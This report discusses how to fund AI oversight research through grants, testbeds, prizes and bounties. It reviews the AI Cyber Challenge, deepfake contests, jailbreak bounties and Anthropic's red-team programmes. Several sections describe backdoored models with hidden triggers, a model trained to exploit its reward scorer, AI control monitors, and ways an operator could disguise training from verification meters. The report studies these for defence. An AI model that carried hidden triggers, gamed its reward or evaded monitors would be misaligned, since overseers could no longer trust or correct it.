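Funders can also give researchers computing and office space directly. The Alignment Project offers cloud credits, which pay for renting computers over the internet, and API credits, which pay for sending queries to a commercial AI model. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the cloud credits were worth up to £5 million. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a 2026 call for proposals, let applicants request any combination of grants, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.

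Credits can be cheap for the donor. A cloud company that gives away £100,000 of time on otherwise idle machines loses little more than the cost of electricity, while the researcher saves the full price. If paying customers want the same machines, the company gives up income and may be less generous. Credits are also less flexible than cash, because a team that needs another engineer can't use them to pay a salary.

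The access a team needs depends on its tool. API credits may be enough for testing whether a chatbot deceives its users. An interpretability researcher needs a model with published weights or the developer's help. Testing a new model before its release requires the developer's permission, even with a large grant.

The OpenAI Foundation plans to make such support a programme of its own. Its job advertisement describes a team that will supply grantees with "AI resources". One specialist's duties include obtaining model access and tokens (the units of text that models process and companies bill by) from OpenAI. The foundation may also buy or rent computing power elsewhere.

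### Testbeds and a verifiable data centre

Cloud credits are not much help to a team building a verification device, because the team can't open a cloud company's server, attach a sensor to the power cable or try to drill through the casing. It needs its own machine, and IFP puts the price of a single state-of-the-art AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars. A rack-scale system, in which many chips work together as one large machine, can cost more than $3 million.

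The Alignment Project normally awards at most £1 million, which would pay for less than half of such a system. Its rules also exclude equipment meant mainly for use after the funded project ends. Longview's entire call for proposals, at the top of its funding range, would have bought three racks and left almost nothing for engineers.

IFP therefore proposes shared testbeds. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and industry would jointly lead an AI Verification Consortium, which would ask AI companies and large cloud providers to donate hardware. Teams from government, business and non-profits could then build prototypes on it, tamper with them and break them. Sharing suits this work because a team may need a rack for only a few weeks at a time. The consortium would have to allow for repairs and replacements, since one team's experiment could damage a machine that another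 team needs.

Even if a meter works on one rack in a testbed, meters, secure chips and inspection software may not work together in a large data centre at a reasonable cost. To test whether they do, IFP wants the consortium to coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, probably through a series of pilot projects. Intelligence agencies and other skilled attackers would look for ways to evade its checks. The project would also produce something individual suppliers have little reason to fund, a complete design that other data centres could copy.

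IFP also recommends programmes at two US agencies:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would pay for complete prototypes that let AI companies prove claims about their computing without exposing private data. IFP's precedent is Project Vela, through which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that restricted nuclear tests.
- The NSF would fund the underlying science, perhaps through agreements with industry or its X-Labs initiative, which supports organisations working on problems that university and company labs can't easily solve.

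Either agency could later use SBIR grants, the type that Howell studied, for start-ups whose verification products might find customers. IFP reserves these grants for technologies with commercial potential, which fits the evidence from energy. The Vela precedent is partly encouraging because it shows a government paying to develop verification technology for its own use. But the two governments had a specific treaty to verify, whereas DARPA would have to guess what a future AI agreement might limit.

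### When AI companies fund the people who check them

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the fund. These companies have money, expertise and an interest in solving alignment, but some of the research they fund could embarrass them or strengthen the case for regulating them.

A company could influence this research by choosing what to fund, without interfering in any study. It could pay for work on making models more obedient and decline to pay for devices that would let a government inspect its data centres. Even if every funded study were honest, researchers would neglect the tools that the company liked least. The Alignment Project leaves some room for this, because the AI Security Institute lets each funder score applications by its own criteria.

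Researchers may also avoid unwelcome findings because they hope for another grant. In the earlier example of $2.2 million grants for $2 million projects, the expected surplus from future grants is worth $2 million to the researcher today. If one company provided all the money, it could threaten the whole $2 million. If it provided a fifth and the other funders would carry on without it, only about $400,000 would be at risk. Pooling money from many funders therefore protects researchers, as long as the rest can afford to continue when one leaves.

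Pooling does much less for access. If OpenAI stops a researcher from testing its unreleased models, no other funder can provide that access. Governments have this problem too, since AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Donated hardware is safer because a company that dislikes a testbed's results can't easily take back a server it has given.

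Giving through a charity does not remove the conflict either. At the end of 2025, nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion was in OpenAI shares or rights to them, so a grantee's discovery that lowered the company's value would also make the foundation poorer. The foundation might still welcome the discovery, since its purpose is to ensure that AI benefits everyone, but a field would be unwise to rely on one funder in that position.

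Overlaps between grantees and advisers raise a similar concern. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, as does a Google DeepMind scientist, and Bengio's organisation, LawZero, received a grant. The field is so small that a fund that avoided every such overlap would lose many of its best advisers. AISI had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals, which partly separates advising the programme from choosing the winners.

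Grant terms can protect researchers more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to a research network studying the effects of AI on children. The money supports tools for measuring those effects, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) that the teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. These terms are a firmer promise than the Alignment Project's case-by-case approach to publication. If a project depends on a company's models, the terms should also guarantee access until the work is finished. Otherwise the company could stop an unwelcome study before it produced anything to publish.

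## What have past prizes and bounties achieved?

The outcome of a prize is simpler to record than that of a grant, because either somebody met the win condition or nobody did. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 inducement prizes, which are rewards announced in advance for solving a stated problem. Sponsors had paid out 12 of them, after a median of three years. Two ended without a winner, one ended in a partial award, and three were still open.

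These 18 are examples, not a random sample. XPRIZE ran 15 of them, and Cuéllar and colleagues were arguing for 18 new prizes of their own. One entry in the table covers all of Kaggle, a website that hosts hundreds of data-science competitions. Such competitions usually pay the highest scorers, so they nearly always have a winner, even if the best entry is poor.

Prizes can also be awarded only after long delays and disputes. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), an incomplete list that took 10 to 12 hours to research, records the British government's 1714 longitude prize only as "Awarded". John Harrison solved the problem of measuring longitude at sea in the 1750s, but according to *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), he waited until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. The paper also notes that teams often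 spend far more than they could win. The 26 teams that competed for the $10 million XPRIZE for private spaceflight spent over $100 million in total.

### A century of farm machinery

Brunt and colleagues looked for firmer evidence in the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for new machinery at its annual show. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 machines and the society made 1,986 awards. It announced the prizes a year ahead and tested the entries rigorously. Reapers had to cut real crops at harvest time, and engineers measured how much force it took to pull each plough. The cash prizes averaged only about a third of the price of one machine, but winners could advertise the society's approval.

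A simple comparison of prize years with other years could mislead, since the society might offer prizes for whatever inventors were already improving fastest. From 1856 to 1872, though, it followed a three-year rotation that it had fixed in 1855. Machines for tillage and drainage came first, then machines for growing and harvesting crops, then machines for preparing crops and animal feed. A category's turn therefore had nothing to do with how its technology was getting on. For each category and year, Brunt and colleagues estimated

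E(patents) = exp(γ₁ · money + γ₂ · medals + controls)

Here money is the logarithm of the cash offered and medals is the number of medals offered. The controls account for lasting differences between categories, good and bad years, and trends within each category. One more medal multiplies the expected number of patents by e^γ₂.

During the rotation, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in the category. It was also associated with 18% more patents that the owner later paid £50 to renew, a sign that they had value, but this estimate was less certain after controlling for the cash on offer. Doubling the cash added less than 1% to the number of patents. Over the whole century, neither cash nor medals had a statistically significant effect on patents, so the positive result rests on 17 years of data. Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors left other categories to compete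 for the prizes. Some inventors may have delayed their inventions until the year their category was eligible, or patented more because they feared that rivals at the show would copy them.

This gives some support to Delaney's view that prestige can partly replace money as an incentive. But medals probably worked because farmers bought the machines, so winning one could increase an inventor's sales. A medal can't do that for the maker of an AI verification device while nobody is buying them.

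The society also let inventors hold patents on the machines they entered. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand awards by an older body, the Royal Society of Arts, which at first refused to reward patented inventions. Inventors with something valuable to sell typically patented it and ignored the prizes.

In 1877, agricultural judges withheld a gold medal for a machine that binds sheaves of corn because none of the entries worked well enough. The competition stayed open, and an improved American machine won the next year.

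### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and a US health research agency, ARPA-H, ran a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. These systems use AI to protect ordinary software, so they aren't strictly AI oversight tools. The contest is still a good precedent for oversight prizes because it had a clear test and large prizes, and researchers have followed what happened to the winners.

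DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal and seven reached the final in August 2025, where the top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Finalists had to agree to publish their systems before they could accept a prize. Each finalist also received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial AI models, so the contest combined push and pull funding.

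For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs and let the systems run on their own for about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A working patch earned up to six points and an input that triggered the flaw earned up to two, because a repair helps developers more than proof of a flaw. Late submissions lost up to half their points. Teams also lost 6% of their score for a challenge if half their submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were.

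The organisers didn't get all this right at first. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw its own system had found, which disadvantaged teams that were good at fixing flaws but bad at finding them. In the final, the organisers judged each patch against the flaws found by every team. Three unscored practice rounds let the organisers and teams find faults in their systems before any money depended on them.

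Together, the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal figures a year earlier were 37% and 25%. Commercial AI models also improved a lot during that year, so the prize doesn't account for the whole difference.

The systems found some flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste reports that engineers reproduced 27 issues, but some were not security problems by the affected project's standards, and developers had already fixed others.

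DARPA's most quoted figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. A task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, an assessment of someone else's bug report, or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports $359,000 in total spending on computing and AI models in the final, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that were patched. Neither figure includes the prizes or the teams' two years of work.

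To measure how hard the problems were, Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the finalists, also ran simple existing tools on the 63 flaws under ideal conditions. A standard program that feeds software varied inputs found 34 of them, and a general-purpose coding agent correctly patched 33. The competing systems found 22 that the standard program missed, so the teams improved on what was available. But several systems broke down partway through the final, and Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept running. A system that reliably applied only the basic methods would have finished in the top three.

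Relying on software alone to decide who gets paid is risky. In the same experiment, the coding agent produced patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing the underlying fault, and others changed the program's behavior in ways that its tests didn't cover.

### Getting the winners into use

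The finalists published their code, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven systems more than half a year after the final and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for a cloud environment that the organisers then shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Researchers also could not take a good component out of any of the systems and combine it with another team's.

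None of this broke the rules, since the contest scored complete systems running on the cloud it provided. Chin and colleagues built a framework that lets such systems run on an ordinary local machine. Most of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind Team Atlanta. They moved the winning system onto the framework and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took over the framework in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

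DARPA and ARPA-H had also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 they had paid $830,000 for 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, an average of $10,000 per flaw, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. The work has continued since the payments stopped. Woeste reports that one of the seven systems, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that developers have fixed 36 of them.

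Companies that run power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure have been much slower to take part. Theori, which came third and now sells a version of its system, told Cybersecurity Dive it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators believe their own security staff are enough, and others are interested but can't get permission. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, has had more success with medical devices through a partnership with the US health department, but it had to build an entirely new system for that work.

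The prize led to tools that people use, after a second round of engineering and payments that the original win condition hadn't covered. It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the prize. By 2026 general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could also find serious flaws, and AI companies had plenty of commercial reasons to build them. The finalists argue that their systems are far cheaper to run, though they have an interest in saying so.

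### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook and several partners launched a $1 million contest in December 2019 for software that detects deepfakes, videos in which AI has altered a person's face or voice. They supplied about 115,000 videos for training. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports 2,114 participants and 35,109 submitted models. A public leaderboard ranked the models on one set of videos, but the prizes depended on how they did on a separate set of 10,000 that entrants never saw, which included real and fake clips from the internet.

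The best model on the public set was right 82.56% of the time. The best model on the unseen videos was right only 65.18% of the time, and it had ranked fourth on the public set. The model that came second on the unseen videos had ranked 37th. Many entrants had evidently tuned their models to the public set.

The judges scored each model by its log loss, the average of −ln(p) over all the videos, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Answering "50% likely to be fake" for every video, which requires no detector, scores ln 2, or about 0.69. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that 60% of submissions did at least as well as that, so the other 40% did worse.

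The winner scored 0.42798 and the runner-up 0.42842. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) argues that the top five were so close that removing a few fakes or blurring the videos slightly more could have changed their order. Luck may therefore have decided who won the larger prizes.

The hidden test stopped Facebook from paying for models that only looked best on the leaderboard, but the winners still weren't good enough to use. Engadget wrote at the time that readers shouldn't expect Facebook to use them on its site soon. *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*, by Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, described plans to include top entries in FakeFinder, a platform from the technology group IQT Labs. A year later, the organisers of another contest retested the top two models and reported the results in *DFGC 2021* (2021). Both models still did well on videos like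 those they had trained on. They did poorly on clips from the internet, and even worse on fakes that the new contest's entrants had designed to fool detectors.

Deepfake detectors have improved since 2020, but so have deepfakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on material that had circulated on social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, in that test, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) then reported 81% accuracy on the same benchmark from retuning a simple older method, compared with 82% for the leading commercial detector. *DF26* (September 2026) likewise reported that most detectors did well on an older test set but worse on videos from newer generators.

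### Contests to write better tests

Two smaller contests paid people to find or build tests of AI models. In 2022, a group of AI safety researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Developers usually expect a bigger model to be better, so they could easily miss a fault that grows with size. The organisers ran each entrant's test questions on models of many sizes, and reviewers judged how strong and important the effect was.

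The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize or any of the $20,000 second prizes. Like the agricultural judges, the organisers kept to the standard they had set, and they spent about a fifth of the prize money.

Researchers at Google soon tried the 11 tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computing as any in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with model size on only four of the tasks. On six others, it fell at first and then recovered in the largest model. The contest produced a paper, a public dataset and a useful lesson about extrapolating from small models, but it didn't give developers warning signs they could rely on for the next generation of models.

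In March 2024, the non-profit Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a competition that offered $250,000 for new benchmarks, or standard tests, of AI safety. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, it drew nearly 100 submissions. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each.

One of the $50,000 winners, AgentDojo, measures whether an AI agent can do its job safely while under attack. The security start-up Invariant Labs, which built it with the university ETH Zurich, released it and presented it at a leading conference in 2024, before SafeBench stopped taking entries. The team may have had the prize in mind from the start, but both groups had other good reasons to do the work. The award may have brought AgentDojo more attention without having much influence on whether it was built.

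Another first-prize winner, Cybench, tests how well AI models can hack. Stanford Law School describes it as a collaboration between two of the university's research centres, which again suggests that the project did not depend on the prize. AI companies have used Cybench in their safety reports on new models. By early 2026 the strongest models could solve nearly all of its tasks, so it no longer helped much to tell them apart.

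### Bounties

A bounty stays open and pays for each finding that qualifies. It suits problems like software flaws, where nobody knows how many there are or who will find the next one. DARPA's finalists earned about $10,000 for each real flaw, which was close to a bounty, except that only seven teams could claim it.

Frontier developers run two main types of bounty. Security bounties cover ordinary flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' data. OpenAI raised its top payment for these from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Safety bounties cover failures of the model's own safeguards and have tended to pay less. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer a range of questions about biological or similar weapons. OpenAI required the same method to work on all ten of its test questions.

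Two earlier Anthropic programmes suggest that an unclaimed bounty is limited evidence that a safeguard works. In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype safeguard. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack a revised version. Within about a week, four of 339 participants had beaten all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The revised version was less strict about refusing harmless questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, if Anthropic had stopped after the first programme, it would have had too much confidence in its approach.

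Safety bounties usually require secrecy. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. In ordinary software, researchers often publish a flaw once the maker has fixed it. A jailbreak is harder to publish safely, because the same method may work on another company's model and the answers it produces may be dangerous. But if nothing is published, other developers can't protect themselves, and outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or just paid for silence. A company could at least publish how many people took part, how long they spent, how many findings qualified and how quickly it dealt with them, since this information would be of little help to an attacker.

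Someone also has to check the claims people submit for a prize or bounty. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, as Chin and colleagues describe. The AI Cyber Challenge reduced this problem by deducting points for wrong answers. The Royal Agricultural Society charged non-members an entry fee and returned it if the machine was new, whether or not it worked. An AI company could copy this fairly easily, though even a small fee might put off a student who has found a serious flaw but never claimed a bounty.

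### Which contests left something usable

The amount of prize money doesn't explain the results very well. The deepfake contest had four times as much money as SafeBench and produced mainly a dataset and leaderboard scores. Researchers could use SafeBench's winning benchmarks as soon as they were published, because benchmarks don't need to be manufactured or sold. The Inverse Scaling Prize also produced tests, but it rewarded a scientific finding about the models of 2022, and results from larger models soon overturned much of it.

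The tools that lasted longest did a job that stayed roughly the same after the contest. A reaper that worked in the trial field would work on a nearby farm, and a system that could repair one open-source program had a reasonable chance of repairing another. Even then, getting a winning entry into regular use took farmers with money to spend or a further $830,000 from the US government. Deepfake detectors faced opponents who could change their methods as soon as the judging ended. A bounty handles that better because it never closes, but it only pays people to find flaws, and the company still has to fix them.

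## Which oversight problems could a prize be written for?

A prize sponsor has to turn a goal, such as detecting secret AI training, into a test that entrants can understand and a judge can run. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) lists three design questions: the size of the purse, the treatment of intellectual property, and rules that are "transparent, simple, and unbiased".

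A prize with simple rules is easy to exploit. Suppose a sponsor offers $1 million for the first program that can tell, with 95% accuracy, whether a data centre is training a new AI model or running finished ones. If only 5% of the test recordings come from training, a program that always answers "running" wins the money. Setting separate targets for missed training and false alarms would prevent this. As in the deepfake contest, the judge also needs recordings that no entrant has seen, including some from people who are trying to fool the programs. Without limits on cost and running time, the winner might be too slow or expensive for any data centre to install. Both sides also have to trust the judge, who must have no stake in any of the teams.

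Some oversight problems meet these requirements much more easily than others.

### Faster cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An AI company could use one to show that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model secret. IFP considers these proofs far too slow for the most advanced AI systems and suggests a prize for speeding them up.

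Success here is unusually easy to check because a computer can test whether each proof is valid and time how long it took to produce. The precedent is ZPrize, a series of industry-funded contests that paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, with up to 150 times in one category, and all the entries are open source.

Entrants could still cheat by using a smaller model, rounding its numbers more coarsely or weakening the proof's security, so the rules would have to specify the model size, rounding and security level. A flawed method might also let someone "prove" a false statement. The sponsor could hold back part of the prize for a few months and offer a bounty to anyone who gets a false proof past the checker.

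The target also has to be realistic. Suppose a proof takes 10,000 times as much computing as the work it describes, and data centre operators would accept twice as much. Even if each contest cut the proof's computing by a factor of 11.3, reaching that target would take four contests. A payment for each tenfold improvement would suit this problem better than a single prize for reaching the final target.

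A fast proof would still cover only the work that a company declares, so a company could prove everything about one model while secretly training another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats detecting undeclared work as a separate problem.

### Finding a planted behaviour

As an example of an interpretability problem suited to a prize, Delaney cites a $50,000 contest that the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran in February 2026. The organisers had trained three large language models to behave normally until they received a secret trigger, and entrants had to find the triggers. Anyone could download the models and practise on a smaller one.

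The organisers had planted the triggers themselves, so they knew the correct answers. But the instructions reproduced in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* asked only for a prompt that causes "dramatically different behavior", which language models can show for many reasons besides a planted trigger.

In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed in March that he had found the triggers for all three models and the practice one. His triggers made the models repeat a hostile phrase 100 times, which they normally refused to do, and another entrant agreed that he had "completely solved the challenge". The results Jane Street published in May showed that all his answers were wrong, but a judge without the answer key could easily have paid him. The first model's real trigger was a starting grid for the Game of Life, a mathematical game, which made the model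 work out the next grid. Kruger had instead found that models become more compliant when asked to play a character.

Kruger had also searched the puzzle-makers' websites for interests that might have inspired a trigger. His resulting guess was wrong, but a lucky guess could have won money without producing a method that works on a model built by strangers.

According to tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 100 people entered, about 15 found the practice trigger, three fully solved the first model, and nobody solved the other two. The practice trigger was supposed to be the first 15 digits of pi, but it often worked when someone just mentioned pi. A contest therefore needs a rule for answers that are close to the intended trigger but don't match it exactly.

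A prize may also need a way to reward discoveries that aren't in the answer key. For example, tushard found that some harmless-looking instructions repeatedly made the first model write code that handled passwords insecurely. This had nothing to do with the planted trigger and may have been ordinary sensitivity to wording, but a company about to use the model would still want to know about it.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* has a tighter win condition. There are seven models: one for teaching, five decoys and one with a hidden trigger. Entrants must find the exact trigger sentence, which anyone can check by typing it in. Before launch, the organiser made a cryptographic commitment to the answer, a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change. The organiser reports that every published scanner that could run on a language model missed the trigger, and that a couple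 rated a clean model as more suspicious than the one with the trigger.

Both contests pay for the solution to one puzzle. A sponsor who wanted a reusable tool could instead run each entry on 40 new models, half of them clean, and count the false alarms. Making that many large models would be expensive. zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, says the Jane Street organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to make three models. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that comes to $50,000, as much as the prize.

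The planted fault should also resemble faults that might arise by accident. Few developers worry that their model has a hidden response to the digits of pi. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked teams who didn't know this to investigate the model. A contest built this way would have a known answer and a more realistic fault.

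Delaney warns that interpretability research may change direction within a year, which could make a prize for a particular technique obsolete. A prize for finding the fault by any method would be less vulnerable to such a change.

### Reading a data centre's power use

IFP also proposes a prize for software that works out what a data centre is doing from its power use, temperature and similar readings. Training tends to draw more power, with large peaks when many chips work in step, while running finished models can draw less power, and more evenly. Early evidence suggests that telling them apart may be trivial if the operator isn't hiding anything, so a prize for that case could be largely unnecessary. Nobody knows yet whether the method works when an operator makes training look like ordinary use or tampers with the meter.

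Delaney is optimistic about verification because people are confident that certain devices would be useful and can specify them in a lot of technical detail. His example is equipment that would limit an existing data centre to running finished models. He suggests a prize for a working prototype that meets set standards of cost and quality.

This is convincing for a meter's price or precision. Resistance to cheating is harder to specify, because a judge can test only the attacks somebody has thought of. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems in this area, including how to predict the power a job should use, how to detect programs designed to fool spot checks, and how to build tamper-proof enclosures. They suggest that a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, could help test proposed solutions.

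### A sample win condition

Here is a possible win condition for a workload classifier. All the thresholds are invented for illustration.

- Each entry consists of a meter and software. For every one-hour session, the software reports whether a cluster of AI chips spent more than 10% of its computing on training. No human may help with the analysis.
- After entries close, an independent laboratory records 1,000 new sessions, 500 with training and 500 without. A red team disguises half of the training sessions and may slow the cluster by up to 20% to do so.
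- The software must detect at least 90% of the undisguised training sessions and at least 90% of the disguised ones.
- It may raise no more than five false alarms in the 500 sessions without training, or 1%.
- The equipment may cost no more than $20,000 per rack and slow the chips by no more than 1%.
- The first entry to pass wins $3 million.

An operator could beat the winning classifier by training for five minutes in every hour, which is under the 10% limit. Over a year, that adds up to 30 days of full-time training. The rules should also limit total training over a longer period.

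The word "training" is another weak point. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, which makes much of the work look like running a finished model. If the laboratory's 500 training sessions included no reinforcement learning, a classifier could win without being able to detect it.

An entry that isn't good enough could also pass by chance. Suppose a classifier meets the other targets but has a true false-alarm rate of 2%, twice the limit. It has about a 1 in 15 chance of passing by raising five or fewer false alarms in 500 sessions. The rules don't limit the number of attempts, and over ten attempts on new recordings, the classifier has about a one in two chance of passing at least once. The laboratory could limit attempts and make the winner pass a second test.

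Even a true false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high. If one session in 1,000 involves forbidden training, then in 100,000 sessions the classifier would catch 90 of the 100 violations and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 8% of its alarms would be real. That might be acceptable if an alarm led to a spot check, but not if it led one government to accuse another. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the laboratory would need about 3,000 sessions without training and no false alarms, which would take four months on one cluster.

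The red team needs a reason to try hard, so the sponsor should pay it for every disguised session that goes undetected. The 20% limit is arbitrary, since a determined government might accept a much greater loss of speed. IFP expects disguise to be possible but to slow the operator down considerably, so it might be better to rank the entries by how much an operator has to slow down to fool them. The rules also don't cover tampering with the meter, which would need its own test. Software tuned to one cluster may fail on another, so the laboratory should also test entries on a second cluster with different chips.

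Most of these repairs require more hardware, more recordings or a better-paid red team. The test could end up costing more than the prize.

### From AI control to "solving alignment"

Delaney places AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm, somewhere between hardware and alignment. Entrants could use a weak model to build a supervisor for a stronger one that researchers had trained to misbehave. The supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of the stronger model's harmful actions within a fixed computing budget. A judge can count the harmful actions the supervisor misses, although the result depends on how hard the stronger model tries to hide them.

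Delaney seems right to be pessimistic about a technical test for alignment as a whole, since good behaviour during a trial wouldn't be enough to show that a model is aligned. A prize for a year without a serious incident might go to a model that hadn't had an opportunity to cause one. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, which would pay out only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with great certainty that someone had solved alignment.

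The panel would have trouble deciding how many votes an entry needs to win. Suppose ten judges decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of accepting a correct solution. If the vote must be unanimous, the solution has only a 35% chance of winning, which would put off good teams. If eight votes are enough, the chance rises to 93%. But a persuasive wrong answer that each judge has a 50% chance of accepting would then win about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% under the unanimous rule. With 20 such entries, the chance that at least one wins would be about two in three. Real judges in a small field also read the same papers and talk to each other, so they may share the same mistakes.

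Delaney himself thinks one big prize is probably a poor approach, because he expects progress to come in many small steps. Prizes for the best safety papers would reward those steps but require more judging. A reader of his post suggested rewarding whoever "most made things go well" in a given year. In each of the ten years that followed, a different jury would award $10 million for that year's contributions. Covering ten years of contributions would cost $1 billion. Hindsight would make the judging easier, but researchers would have to guess what future juries would value.

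### IFP's two kinds of contest

Under IFP's proposal, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would lead the prize competitions and philanthropists would provide money. Congress appropriated at most $10 million for the whole centre in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so CAISI could not pay for large prizes from its own budget.

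IFP's proposed AI Verification Consortium would first decide which facts about AI workloads people need to verify, and by when. IFP thinks government involvement would help bring rival AI companies together and keep the work relevant to future treaties. But it acknowledges that other governments may trust the technology less if the US government helped develop it.

The simpler contests would be ordinary prizes that are quick to launch and give entrants no hardware or upfront money. IFP suggests starting with faster proofs and workload classification.

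The other design is a grand challenge for a few teams. Expert judges would look for weaknesses in each applicant team's plans and admit the teams with the best ones. Each admitted team would get a small cluster of AI chips and a research budget. The teams would do real AI work and make mock agreements with each other, for example to run finished models but not train new ones. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.

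Teams would have a reason to look for attacks, so the judges would no longer have to think of every one themselves. But two teams could arrange for one to cheat and the other to catch it, then split the reward. The sponsor could prevent this by fining the cheating team at least as much as the other team receives. It should also make teams disclose the weaknesses they used, because they may otherwise save those weaknesses for the next round.

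IFP expects a contest like this to be better than developing the technology without opponents, but not to match an attack by a powerful state. Some agreements, such as one that allows training only to improve a model's alignment, may be impossible to verify even in principle. The hardware would also be expensive, since giving five teams a $10 million cluster each would require donors to provide $50 million of equipment before anyone won a prize.

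The simple prize design fits faster proofs well. IFP also assigns workload classification to this design, with an emphasis on resistance to tampering. But the problems with the sample win condition suggest that a classifier needs the hardware and opponents that the grand challenge would provide.

### What US law already allows

The U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section, 15 U.S.C. 3719, lets the head of any federal agency run prizes that support the agency's mission. Several of its rules deal with problems that prize sponsors often face:

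- The agency must publish the basis for choosing a winner.
- It can't announce a cash prize until Congress has appropriated the money or another funder has committed it in writing.
- Judges may not have a personal or financial interest in any entrant.
- The government can't take rights in an entrant's invention without written consent.

The agency's head must approve awards of more than $1 million, and the agency must give two congressional committees 30 days' notice of any prize above $50 million. Private donors may contribute. Since 2017, companies as well as non-profits have been able to run contests for an agency, though IFP quotes an older version of the law that allowed only non-profits.

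The rules on who can win are a bigger obstacle for verification. A private organisation must be incorporated and mainly based in the United States, and an individual must be a citizen or permanent resident. Amodo, the Sheffield verification company, is British, so it could not win the cash. The law also excludes federal bodies, which rules out CAISI, though IFP lists it as a possible team in the grand challenge. A charity running its own contest outside this law could pay foreign winners, which might also make other governments more willing to trust the result.

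### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* would require the National Science Foundation to set up an AI prize programme within a year. It lists sixteen categories, including health, energy and agriculture. Safety and interpretability share the last category with robustness, privacy, content provenance and several other subjects. The foundation would have to publish clear targets, measures of success and validation methods for each challenge.

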